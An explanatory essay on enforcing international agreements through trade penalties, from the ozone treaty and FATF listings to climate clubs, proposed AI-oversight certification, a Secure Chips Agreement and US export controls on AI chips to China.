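Punishing outsiders usually hurts the punisher too, but this ban did members little harm. It protected their manufacturers from foreign competitors that could still use cheap CFCs, and it removed a reason for factories to move abroad. The economist Scott Barrett argued in his 2003 book *Environment and Statecraft* that staying out was attractive when few states belonged to the treaty, but that once most of the world market was inside, the ban cut an outsider off from its customers and suppliers. South Korea, which made its own CFCs and exported refrigerators and cars, joined in 1992, and studies of the treaty often cite it as a country that the ban persuaded.

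### Paying poorer states to join

The trade ban was a weaker threat to China and India, which had large home markets and could make CFCs themselves. Both refused to join in the 1980s, arguing that rich countries had caused the damage. The treaty already gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. In 1990 its members also created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra costs of switching to other chemicals, such as re-equipping a refrigerator factory. The fund's first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million to follow if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

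Industrial countries have since paid in more than $4 billion. Neither they nor the developing countries that receive the money can change the terms alone. Each group holds seven of the 14 seats on the fund's executive committee, and a decision needs a majority of both groups. Members of the treaty can also tighten the timetable for chemicals it already covers by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both groups, and the new timetable then binds every member.

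### Russia misses the deadline

The ozone treaty has a ten-member Implementation Committee that examines cases of non-compliance. A state can bring a case about itself, and another treaty member or the treaty's secretariat can also bring one. The committee recommends a response, and the full meeting of treaty members decides. The meeting can offer help, issue a caution or suspend the state's rights under the treaty, including its right to trade in the chemicals the treaty controls.

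In 1995 Russia and several other former communist countries announced that they could not stop making CFCs by the 1996 deadline. Russia's economy had collapsed, and its factories had no money for new equipment. In December the treaty's members agreed to support international aid for Russia but tied it to regular progress reports. They also barred Russia from exporting the chemicals to any country outside the former Soviet Union. The other members adopted the decision over Russia's objection.

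Donors then paid to convert Russian industry and close its CFC plants, which stopped production at the end of 2000, five years late. Meanwhile, smugglers sold Russian CFCs in the United States and Europe. Chayes and Chayes would see Russia as a state that lacked the means to comply, while Downs and colleagues would point to the export limits and the conditions on the aid. Russia needed the money, so the threat to withhold it put more pressure on Russia than it would have on a richer violator.

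### The CFC-11 emissions from eastern China

By 2010, governments were reporting almost no production of CFC-11, a chemical used to make foam. In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *Nature* that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 percent, since 2012. The amount in the air was falling more slowly than expected, especially in the northern hemisphere. Old refrigerators and buildings leak CFC-11, but the researchers could not explain the increase without new production.

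A campaign group, the Environmental Investigation Agency, approached Chinese foam makers that year, and 18 companies in ten provinces admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced part of the increase using measurements from two islands downwind of China, one South Korean and one Japanese. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, and the rise came mainly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. It accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. Nobody has located the rest, partly because few stations measure the air from other industrial regions.

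China's government disputed the scale of the problem but inspected foam makers and closed illegal producers. Global emissions fell from about 69,000 tonnes in 2018 to 52,000 in 2019, close to their level before the increase. The treaty's members questioned China at their meetings but never formally found it in breach, and nobody imposed a penalty.

Publicity was enough because the Chinese government had little to lose by stopping the violation. The offenders were small companies breaking Chinese law to save money on foam. China had also received more from the Multilateral Fund than any other country, which gave it another reason to protect its standing in the treaty. The case is therefore weak evidence that the treaty could make China give up something valuable. It does provide good evidence that outsiders can detect a violation without a state's permission, though it took them about five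 years.

### American and European weight behind the treaty

In the mid-1980s the United States and the European Community made about three quarters of the world's CFCs. The treaty could take effect only after countries responsible for two thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so it could not start without the United States and the Community. A trade ban by smaller countries alone would have put little pressure on others.

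The United States also had an unusually strong reason to act. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the country $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. It also estimated that if the United States cut CFCs and no other country did, it would still gain benefits of about $1.4 trillion. The United States thus resembled the large state in the earlier example, which gains from paying for enforcement even if nobody helps.

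American chemical companies also came to support the treaty. They expected new rules at home and wanted their foreign competitors to face the same ones, which *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) gives as one reason for their support. DuPont, the largest producer, could also expect to sell the substitutes.

The treaty needed American and European power to get started, but this did not give the United States or Europe lasting leverage over the other members. The trade ban covers only the listed chemicals and products that contain them, and it stops applying when a state joins or complies. Neither the United States nor Europe can use it to demand anything else. The ban has hardly burdened anyone since the 1990s, because no state remains outside the treaty.

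### How FATF evaluates and lists countries

The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, founded FATF in 1989. It has about 40 members and no treaty. According to FATF (2026), its wider network, which includes regional bodies applying the same standards, covers more than 200 jurisdictions.

The standards consist of 40 recommendations. Under them, countries should, for example, make terrorist financing a crime, require banks to identify their customers, and record who really owns a company. In a mutual evaluation, officials from other countries read the laws of the country under review, visit it, and rate it on each recommendation. They also rate how well its system works in practice against 11 outcomes, such as whether prosecutors convict money launderers. FATF's members then discuss and adopt the officials' report. A country with poor results usually has about a year to improve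 before FATF considers listing it.

| List | Countries after October 2026 | What FATF asks other governments to do |
|---|---|---|
| Grey list | Countries carrying out an agreed plan to fix their weaknesses, among them Vietnam | Take the weaknesses into account |
| Black list, closer checks | Myanmar | Make banks examine transactions more closely |
| Black list, countermeasures | Iran and North Korea | Restrict financial dealings |

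To leave the grey list, a country must complete its plan and pass an inspection. In October 2026 Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco did so, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026). FATF also warned Vietnam that it was moving too slowly. Myanmar may face countermeasures if it makes no further progress by February 2027, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026).

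### Why banks and investors impose the penalty

FATF cannot fine a country or freeze its money, and its members promise no sanctions against countries on the grey list. American banks' legal duties come from American law. National Law Review notes that a grey listing does not by itself require them to make extra checks on every customer connected with the country. The US Treasury's financial-crime bureau tells banks to consider FATF's position when they review their policies, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

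Banks often go further than the law requires. Suppose a New York bank earns $200,000 a year from a small foreign bank's account and spends $150,000 checking its payments. If the foreign bank's country is listed and the checks rise to $250,000, the New York bank loses money on the account. It also risks a large fine if it misses something, like the one BNP Paribas paid over sanctions. So it closes the account, and no government has to persuade others to share the cost of punishing the country. Investors may also demand a higher return or invest elsewhere.

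The political scientist Julia Morse calls this unofficial market enforcement. In a 2019 article and her 2022 book *The Bankers' Blacklist*, she studied how quickly governments criminalized terrorist financing in the way FATF requires. Listed countries did so sooner than comparable unlisted countries, and listing had a stronger effect in economies that depended more on international banks. This pattern supports her explanation, because embarrassment alone should affect governments whether or not they need foreign loans.

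In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold used data on 89 developing and emerging economies from 2000 to 2017 to estimate the effect of grey listing. They found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP, or about $30 billion for an economy of $400 billion. The true effect is probably smaller, because FATF lists countries with weak institutions, which investors may be leaving anyway, and the statistical controls may not fully account for this.

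Other studies found smaller effects. Using SWIFT data, Matthew Collin and colleagues estimated in 2016 that listed countries received up to 10 percent fewer payments from abroad, but did not send fewer. Olga Balakina and colleagues found in 2017 that FATF's earlier blacklist had not generally reduced bank flows to the countries on it. Researchers disagree more about how much money listed countries lose than about whether their governments respond. A government may change its laws because it fears losing investment, even if the loss would be small.

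### Changing laws without stopping crime

FATF reported in 2022 that countries had satisfactorily adopted 76 percent of its recommendations, up from 36 percent in 2012. Countries have done much worse at putting them into practice. In the least developed countries, evaluators rated effectiveness as low for 84 percent of the outcomes they assessed, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. A parliament can pass a law within months, but training investigators and prosecutors takes years. FATF has decided to adapt its assessments to countries with few resources.

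The lists are therefore good evidence that an outside penalty can change legislation. They are much weaker evidence that it reduces money laundering, which is harder to check than a statute because successful launderers leave little trace.

### What the G7 and the dollar contribute

FATF's lists matter because the world's main financial centres heed them. In 2000 and 2001 FATF named 23 countries and territories as uncooperative, including Nauru, the Philippines and Russia. None was a G7 member. If a group of small countries had published the same list, a bank in New York or London could have ignored it.

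FATF can still act against fairly powerful states. It has put Türkiye, South Africa, the United Arab Emirates and Bulgaria, an EU member, on the grey list. But it did not list the United States after a 2016 evaluation rated the country non-compliant on four recommendations, including the one on company ownership. The Tribune reports that FATF adopted a new evaluation of the United States in October 2026, for publication in December. FATF's members decide by consensus, which also protects states with powerful allies. They suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but have never agreed to blacklist it, despite Ukraine's requests.

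Governments have also used the lists in their own disputes. The United States and its allies campaigned to put Pakistan on the grey list in 2018 and succeeded after China dropped its objection. In 2021 India's foreign minister told members of his party that Indian efforts had kept Pakistan on the list. Pakistan still left it in 2022, after completing the 34 items in its published plan. India could influence how strictly other members judged Pakistan, but it could not add demands about Kashmir. The US Treasury's sanctions list lacks this protection, because the US government both names the targets and decides what they must do to be removed.

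### Nordhaus's climate club

The economist William Nordhaus turned the idea of penalising outsiders into a general model in his 2015 article *Climate Clubs*. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions is a public good, so each country gains by leaving the cost to others. In his model, a club of countries agrees on a minimum price for carbon dioxide emissions and puts the same tariff on all imports from non-members. A tariff only on products that cause high emissions would be too small to persuade a country to join.

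The size of the club matters. Suppose a country exports goods worth 200 units a year, the club charges a 3 percent tariff, and the exporting country bears all of it.

| Share of its exports sold to the club | Cost of staying out | Does joining pay if the rule costs 5 units? | If the rule costs 20 units? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 | No | No |
| 50% | 3 | No | No |
| 90% | 5.4 | Yes | No |

The country stays out if the club buys a tenth of the country's exports, but joins if the club buys nine tenths and the rule costs 5 units. If the rule costs 20 units, a tariff of 10 percent or less could not bring the country in, even if all its customers belonged to the club.

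Nordhaus found the same pattern with 15 regions and more realistic estimates. Without a tariff, no large club lasted, and regions acting in their own interest chose an average carbon price about a tenth of what would be best for the world. With a target price of $25 per tonne, a tariff of a few percent brought in nearly every region. With a target of $100, even a 10 percent tariff could not hold a large club together. This agrees with Downs and colleagues' model, in which deeper cuts needed a heavier threat.

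The members also gain from the tariff, since it brings in revenue and lowers the price foreigners can charge. This gives them a reason to punish outsiders, provided the outsiders do not retaliate. The model leaves out retaliation, which would be the obvious response of a large economy. Nordhaus also acknowledged that governments would have to change trade law to allow such tariffs.

No government has set up a club of this kind. The closest example is the EU's charge on the carbon in imports of steel, cement and a few other goods, in force since January 2026. The EU exempts countries that take part in its emissions trading system or have linked their own to it, such as Norway and Switzerland. But the charge depends on each product's emissions and doesn't apply to most trade, so it puts far less pressure on outsiders than a tariff on everything they sell. The main evidence for climate clubs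 is therefore the model and the ozone treaty, though complying with that treaty was far cheaper.

### Certifying countries' AI oversight

Trager and colleagues would apply the same design to AI. States would found an International AI Organization to certify whether a country regulates its civilian AI companies to a common standard. Trager and colleagues leave out military AI because they expect agreement on it to take longer. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) also cites FATF and the UN agencies for aviation and shipping as examples of how an organisation can monitor governments without regulating companies itself.

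The International Civil Aviation Organization, for example, audits each country's oversight of its airlines and publishes the results, but it cannot ground an aircraft. The US aviation regulator can ban a country's airlines from flying to the United States if it finds that the country falls short of the international standard. China and the EU have similar rules.

In the AI scheme, countries would require licences for three things:

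- training and deploying any model that used more than a set amount of computation, for example 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations
- companies that train such models
- data centres above a certain size, for example 1,000 advanced chips

Certified countries would refuse to import goods that incorporate AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export chips and other inputs to them. A government without the staff to inspect its own companies could ask the new organisation to do it. That would make joining easier, though the government would still impose the penalties itself.

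To overcome the free-rider problem, Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement itself a condition of certification. A member that kept trading with an uncertified country would lose its own certificate, and the other members would then have to stop trading with it. Punishment would be the default, and a state would need the others' agreement to refrain from it. The same rule could make the scheme collapse quickly. If a member with a very large market left, every remaining member would have to cut off trade with it or abandon the rule, and Trager and colleagues warn that the exit of a few such members could set off a chain of departures.

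The import ban would be hard to enforce because it would apply to goods "whose supply chains embody AI" from an uncertified country, and a customs officer cannot see this by inspecting a car or a piece of software. The ozone treaty's members had the same problem in 1993 with circuit boards, because inspection could not show how a factory had cleaned them. A ban on AI services sold directly by companies in an uncertified country would be much easier to apply. Trager and colleagues accept that governments would have to develop better controls on software.

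Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, suggest that a few major players could begin without everyone's agreement and that their trade rules would draw in others. For this to work, the founders must buy enough of the outsiders' exports, or sell them enough of what they need, that the outsiders would rather join than lose the trade.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

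Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a narrower penalty. An International AI Agency would set safety and security standards and check whether countries comply. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. He takes this from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids members from supplying nuclear material to non-nuclear states without IAEA safeguards. A country that came into compliance could buy chips again.

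The penalty would apply to very few goods. Belfield and his co-authors estimated that the chips in question make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. Few countries can make them, so only a small group would have to take part. Chip makers and the largest buyers would first report every transfer to a registry, and auditors would check the records. Later chips could carry features that confirm the chip's location or disable it if its licence isn't renewed.

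Belfield argues that countries cannot escape by stockpiling chips, because each generation is soon out of date. He also expects members to act against "compute havens", countries that would attract AI companies with lax rules as tax havens attract money. Members' own companies would lose business to these havens, so members would have a commercial reason to enforce the agreement, as the governments of CFC manufacturers did.

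Unlike a tariff, withholding chips can prevent a violation as well as punish it. A state that expects to gain enormously from a forbidden training run may accept a 10 percent tariff, but it cannot carry out the run without enough chips. The penalty therefore doesn't have to outweigh the gain, but it does have to last, and smuggling, more efficient software and chip factories elsewhere would all weaken it. Belfield acknowledged all three, but judged in 2024 that smuggling was fairly small and that a home-grown chip supply was years or decades away.

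Under the agreement, a multilateral body would judge compliance and a small bloc would punish violations. This could limit the bloc's leverage if its members had to sell chips to every compliant country, but neither proposal guarantees such sales. Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary but probably not sufficient for buying chips, since governments already restrict chip sales for other reasons. A country could then accept inspections and still not receive chips, much as Iran lost its sanctions relief while complying. Belfield also acknowledges that countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could resent a divide between countries allowed advanced chips and those denied them.

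### Whether AI meets the conditions

Cheap substitutes made the ozone treaty tolerable. Manufacturers learned to make refrigerators and foam with other chemicals, often at a lower cost than they had feared, and consumers hardly noticed. Frontier AI has no such substitute if a government wants the capability itself. A limit high enough to allow most commercial uses would be easier to accept, but a ban on superintelligence would forbid what its developers hope to sell.

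Each new substitute for CFCs made the ozone treaty easier to comply with, whereas better algorithms make it easier to cheat on a computation limit, because they reduce the computing power needed to build a given AI system. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, expect this to make any fixed limit out of date, and propose that experts revise it regularly. The ozone treaty provides a precedent, since its members can change its timetables by a two-thirds vote. But each time the computation limit was lowered, the rules would cover more companies and smaller data centres, and inspection would cost more.

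Any government can measure CFC-11 because it mixes into the world's air, whereas a training run leaves no such trace. Belfield expects the largest runs of 2030 to need about 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses. Satellites can photograph buildings and power lines on that scale but can't detect what the chips inside are computing. Inspectors could more easily check whether a country had the required laws and licensing office, as FATF does. FATF's record shows that such checks may reveal little about what companies actually do.

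The biggest difference is in the gains from cheating. Chinese foam makers saved some money on each batch, and their government had no reason to defend them. A government that believed AI would decide its military position might protect a violator or be one itself. This is the country in the illustration above that loses 20 units, or far more, under the rule. Maas and Villalobos caution in *International AI Institutions* that proposals modelled on organisations founded decades ago often understate how much international politics has changed since. For AI, the difference in what states could gain by cheating seems a more serious obstacle than those political changes.

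These conditions are easier to meet for countries that use AI than for countries competing to lead it. A state with no frontier developer gives up little by licensing its data centres, and it has much to lose if it cannot buy chips or sell to the largest markets. Certification and chip controls could plausibly bring in most such states, as the ozone treaty's trade ban brought in South Korea. They would put much less pressure on the United States, because most of the penalty would be losing access to its market and its companies' products. Belfield thinks the most likely version of the agency would consist of American allies and leave out China. In the ozone treaty, by contrast, the governments with the power to punish outsiders had accepted the same limits.

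## American export controls on AI chips

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would work only if the few countries that make advanced chips refused the same sales. During the Cold War, Western governments coordinated such refusals through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), where any member could block a sale to the Soviet bloc. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, works by consensus, includes Russia and cannot block a sale. Since 2022 the United States has therefore restricted China's access to AI chips mainly through US law, and has pressed other countries to follow.

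The American controls are the only large trial of withholding chips as a penalty, which several proposals for enforcing AI agreements rely on. But the controls do not enforce an agreement themselves. China never accepted a limit on its AI systems, so it has not violated one and cannot gain access to chips by complying. The United States puts no matching limit on its own developers.

### CoCom and Wassenaar

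CoCom operated from 1949 to 1994 without a treaty. By the end it had 17 members: Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. They kept common lists of arms, nuclear goods and industrial technology. A company needed an exception to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc, and any member could block it. In the UN Security Council, by contrast, a permanent member can use its veto to block trade restrictions.

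Each government policed its own companies, and some did so badly. Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese subsidiary of Toshiba, delivered machine tools for shaping submarine propellers to a shipyard in Leningrad. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the computers that controlled the tools. The export papers described simpler equipment that the rules allowed. Hitori Kumagai, who had worked for the trading company that arranged the deal, reported the sale to CoCom in 1985. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine and accepted its denial.

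The United States pursued the case, and in 1987 Japanese police arrested two of the company's executives. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned that July. In 1988 Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years, and stopped US agencies from buying from the parent companies. Japan lengthened prison sentences for illegal exports and hired more inspectors. American officials blamed the machines for quieter Soviet submarines, although the submarines had started getting quieter before the machines arrived.

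CoCom had set the rule in this case but could not impose a penalty. Toshiba Machine had sold the first four machines for about $17 million, while Toshiba sold goods worth billions of dollars a year in the United States. Toshiba was therefore in the same position as a large European bank that should drop its Iranian customers to keep its access to dollars.

The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom in 1996 and now has 42 members, not including China. The members agree on lists of goods to control, but each government decides for itself what to export. Changing the lists requires consensus, so a country that other members want to restrict can veto additions. Wasil and colleagues note accusations that Russia has blocked updates. The United States and several allies have responded by adopting matching national controls on newer technology outside the arrangement.

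### Who controls which stage

No country makes advanced AI chips by itself.

| Stage | Main suppliers | American hold over it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia and AMD (United States) | Direct |
| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence (United States), Siemens (Germany) | Mostly direct |
| Manufacture | TSMC (Taiwan) | American machines and software in its factories |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Partly direct, partly through machines and software |
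| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML (Netherlands) | American components, including the light source |
| Other chipmaking machines | Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA (United States), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Partly direct |
| Gallium and rare earths | Chinese mines and refineries | None |

Export laws usually cover goods that leave a country, but the American foreign direct product rule also covers some goods that never enter the United States. It applies to goods made abroad with specified American technology or software, or with machines based on them, if either the product or the buyer is listed.

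Suppose a company in Shanghai designs an AI chip and TSMC makes it in Taiwan. TSMC needs an American licence to ship the chip to China because its factory runs on American machines and software. If it ships the chip without one, the United States can fine it and cut off the machines, spare parts and software it needs to serve all its other customers.

In 2020 the United States applied the rule to Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones and telecommunications equipment. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September, although Taiwan's government had not banned the sales. One reason to press companies instead of governments, according to Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) in *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion*, is that a company gives less weight than its government to how giving in affects the rest of the economy. TSMC had to consider losing one large customer, while Taiwan's government might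 also have worried about how much of the island's main industry now depended on American permission.

### From the first controls to the sale of exemptions

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports for the US Commerce Department, restricted sales of powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) summarises that rule and revises part of it. Nvidia had designed two chips, the A800 and H800, that fell just below the limit because they exchanged data with other chips more slowly. In October 2023 BIS changed its thresholds to cover them and extended the controls to more countries and to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

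If Dutch and Japanese companies had replaced American equipment makers in China, the Americans would have lost sales without restricting China's supply. Under American pressure, the Netherlands had kept ASML from sending its most advanced machines there since 2019. In January 2023 the American, Dutch and Japanese governments reached an unpublished understanding on other machines. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment that July, and the Netherlands did so for some of ASML's next most advanced machines in September. Chinese factories stocked up on the machines they could still buy, and China accounted for almost half of ASML's machine sales in the first half of 2024.

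In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*, which extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' summary, *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, the measures aimed to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry. They also restricted high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need. BIS exempted equipment from countries with comparable controls, including Japan and the Netherlands, but not equipment from South Korea. Allies could keep their own licensing systems as long as the United States accepted their decisions.

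In its last days, the Biden administration went much further with its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely, and countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, could buy hardly any. Most other countries would have faced a national limit equal to about 50,000 advanced chips over three years, though companies could obtain more by accepting American security conditions. Ten EU members were in the top group and 17 in the middle one. No other American rule has come as close to a worldwide system that trades chips for compliance. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

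The Trump administration also changed its mind about direct sales to China. In April 2025 it halted sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to meet the 2023 limits, and three months later it allowed them again (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). That August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales. In December, President Trump said Nvidia could also sell the H200, a considerably more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers.

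Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales* (2026) lists the terms that BIS set in January 2026. The number of chips shipped to China could not exceed half the number that went to American customers, and a laboratory in the United States had to test the chips first. The chips come from Taiwan, so the government could charge a 25 percent tariff when they arrived for testing. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but this arrangement let the government collect money from a foreign sale through a tax on imports.

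A 25 percent tariff on H200 sales does not reduce any threat those sales pose to American security. By imposing it, the government began to act more like what Snidal calls a coercive hegemon, which collects payment from others. The tariff also weakened any future claim that the government withholds chips only for safety.

China's government then limited the purchases itself, because it wants Chinese companies to use Chinese chips. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 for permission to enter the mainland, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips in the quarter ending in October. In November it announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them.

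### The rules in force since November 2026

The controls on chip sales had left Chinese companies free to rent computing power. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the 2023 rule required a licence for chips "for an entity" headquartered in China but did not expressly mention such rentals. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, and data centres there served Chinese customers over the internet.

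The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. Its main provisions are:

- A data centre anywhere needs an American licence for advanced chips if it gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, by a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).
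- Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to keep serving these customers.
- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence, unless the buyer is an American company that meets reporting requirements.
- The Commerce Department may add other countries, and may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

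About 40 countries already needed licences, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Many American export rules exempt products with a small American share, but the new rule applies however small that share is, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The new rule also tightens a presumption under which factories must treat advanced chips as restricted unless they know and trust the designer. Israeli designers can no longer qualify as "authorized", according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

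BIS maintains that the 2023 rule already prohibited this renting. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deals contestable. BIS's claim matters to governments that might rely on American assurances, because companies had invested more than $30 billion in data centres in Malaysia and neighbouring countries while the United States did not object to their customers.

A Dubai data-centre company gave up a $49 million land deal in Malaysia the day after the rule took effect, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. Infostart's *Jensen Huang bőrdzsekije újra fénylik, de az Nvidia mozgástere egyre szűkül* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Nvidia told Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that it would stop delivering advanced chips. It was unclear whether the halt was temporary. Nvidia had booked $104 billion of revenue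 through its Singapore subsidiary in the previous year, so the halt could be costly for an American company too.

American companies may also gain. Operators in Southeast Asia need to replace their Chinese customers and may have to cut prices to do so. American cloud companies can take over the capacity those customers used, and they are exempt from the new country licences if they report their purchases. A measure against China has therefore given American companies an advantage over Malaysian and Brazilian competitors that have broken no rule.

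### The arithmetic of leverage

A country threatened with losing a supplier will concede no more than it would lose by switching to the best substitute. Suppose access to American chips is worth 100 units to a country and the best alternative is worth 70. The country would accept an AI rule that left it 20 units worse off, because refusing would leave it 30 units worse off. If the United States also demanded a trade concession worth 12 units, complying with both demands would leave the country 32 units worse off, and it would do better to refuse. Unrelated demands therefore use up leverage that the United States might need for an AI agreement.

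The size of the loss depends on how much of the market the supplier controls and how easily buyers can switch. A standard trade model combines different suppliers' versions of an input and gives the cost of one unit of the mixture as

P = [Σ aᵢpᵢ<sup>1−σ</sup>]<sup>1/(1−σ)</sup>

Here pᵢ is the price of supplier i, aᵢ reflects how much buyers value its version, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch when relative prices change. A supplier's share of spending equals its share of the sum in brackets. If suppliers with a combined share s disappear, a fraction 1 − s of the sum remains, and the cost of the input is multiplied by

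(1 − s)<sup>−1/(σ−1)</sup>

With an elasticity of 3 this becomes 1/√(1−s).

| Share of supply lost | Cost multiplier, elasticity 2 | Elasticity 3 | Elasticity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 80% | 5 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 10 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 99% | 100 | 10 | 3.2 |

The last few suppliers to join the controls matter most. With an elasticity of 3, raising the controlled share from 50 to 60 percent increases the multiplier on the target's cost from 1.4 to 1.6, while going from 80 to 90 percent increases it from 2.2 to 3.2. If American companies made half of a type of chipmaking machine and allied companies another 40 percent, the United States could raise the target's cost by about 40 percent alone and more than triple it with the allies' help. This is why the United States pressed the Netherlands and Japan so hard.

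*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) builds a fuller model on the same idea. In the model, a hegemon threatens to change trade or financial relationships. Its power comes from the efficiency of a shared market, because the alternatives stay small and poor when everyone buys from the largest and cheapest supplier. Maggiori, writing for the IMF (2026), gives the example of financial services, where the United States and its allies have 80 to 90 percent or more of the market in many countries.

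The overall trade balance explains much less about which countries have power over others. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026), a study of trade networks, finds that adding the balance to an explanation of that power improves it by about a thousandth. Malaysia can export more to the United States than it imports from it and still depend on American chips.

The formula has two weaknesses for AI. It assumes that the remaining suppliers can sell as much as buyers want at present prices, but chip factories already running at full capacity cannot meet extra demand. It also measures cost, whereas a limit on frontier AI would depend on whether a state could obtain enough computing power at any price. In the short run, losing a supplier may therefore hurt far more than the table suggests. The loss shrinks over several years as new factories and better designs make switching easier.

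### What the controls have done to China

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October 2026 that remote access supplied about 24 percent of China's AI computing power and smuggling about 22 percent, according to Mint. These figures are uncertain because smugglers do not report their sales. If both sources vanished and the shares of computing power matched the shares of spending, China's costs would rise by about 36 percent under the formula with an elasticity of 3. If the other suppliers could not expand, China would instead lose 46 percent of its computing power. Either outcome would slow China's AI companies but would not stop a government determined to complete one large training run.

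Smuggling has continued partly because few people look for it. The United States had eight export-control officers stationed abroad in 2025, one of whom covered all of Southeast Asia. According to an American indictment, an officer visited a warehouse that December to check a company's Nvidia servers and saw dummies bearing stickers peeled from the real machines. Prosecutors allege that the company had shipped at least $510 million worth of servers to China. The number of officers should reach 20 by the end of 2026, and the administration has asked Congress to pay for 65 by the end of 2027.

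Closing one route can also increase use of the other. Some operators in Southeast Asia served only Chinese customers, and industry officials told Mint that smaller ones may find it more profitable to disappear with their chips and sell them into China.

China's own factories have made progress but have not replaced imports. In 2023 Huawei surprised American officials by releasing a phone with a fairly advanced processor made by the Chinese company SMIC. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Output has grown since, but that figure is far below the nearly 900,000 AI chips that the Trump administration approved for sale to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House committee data summarised in Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*, a compilation of news reports.

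Some of Huawei's chips also came from outside China. In 2024 TSMC learned that parts it had made for another Chinese customer had ended up in Huawei's AI processors. The foreign direct product rule prohibited these sales, but TSMC had not known the real buyer. The United States can claim jurisdiction over a foreign factory without knowing who the factory's real customers are, which is why the newer rules require factories to presume that a chip is restricted.

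Chinese AI models are still only roughly six months behind American ones, according to researchers in both countries cited by Mint. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed to stay within the first export limits. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that year that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

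Supporters of the controls can cite Liang, while opponents can cite V3. The six-month gap cannot settle the argument because nobody knows how large it would be without the controls. The United States also repeatedly reopened legal routes to chips, so the policy has been tried only in a looser form. Four years of these looser controls did not keep China from training models close to the frontier. Under an agreement that forbade a particular capability, a six-month delay would be of little use unless the other parties could act in that time.

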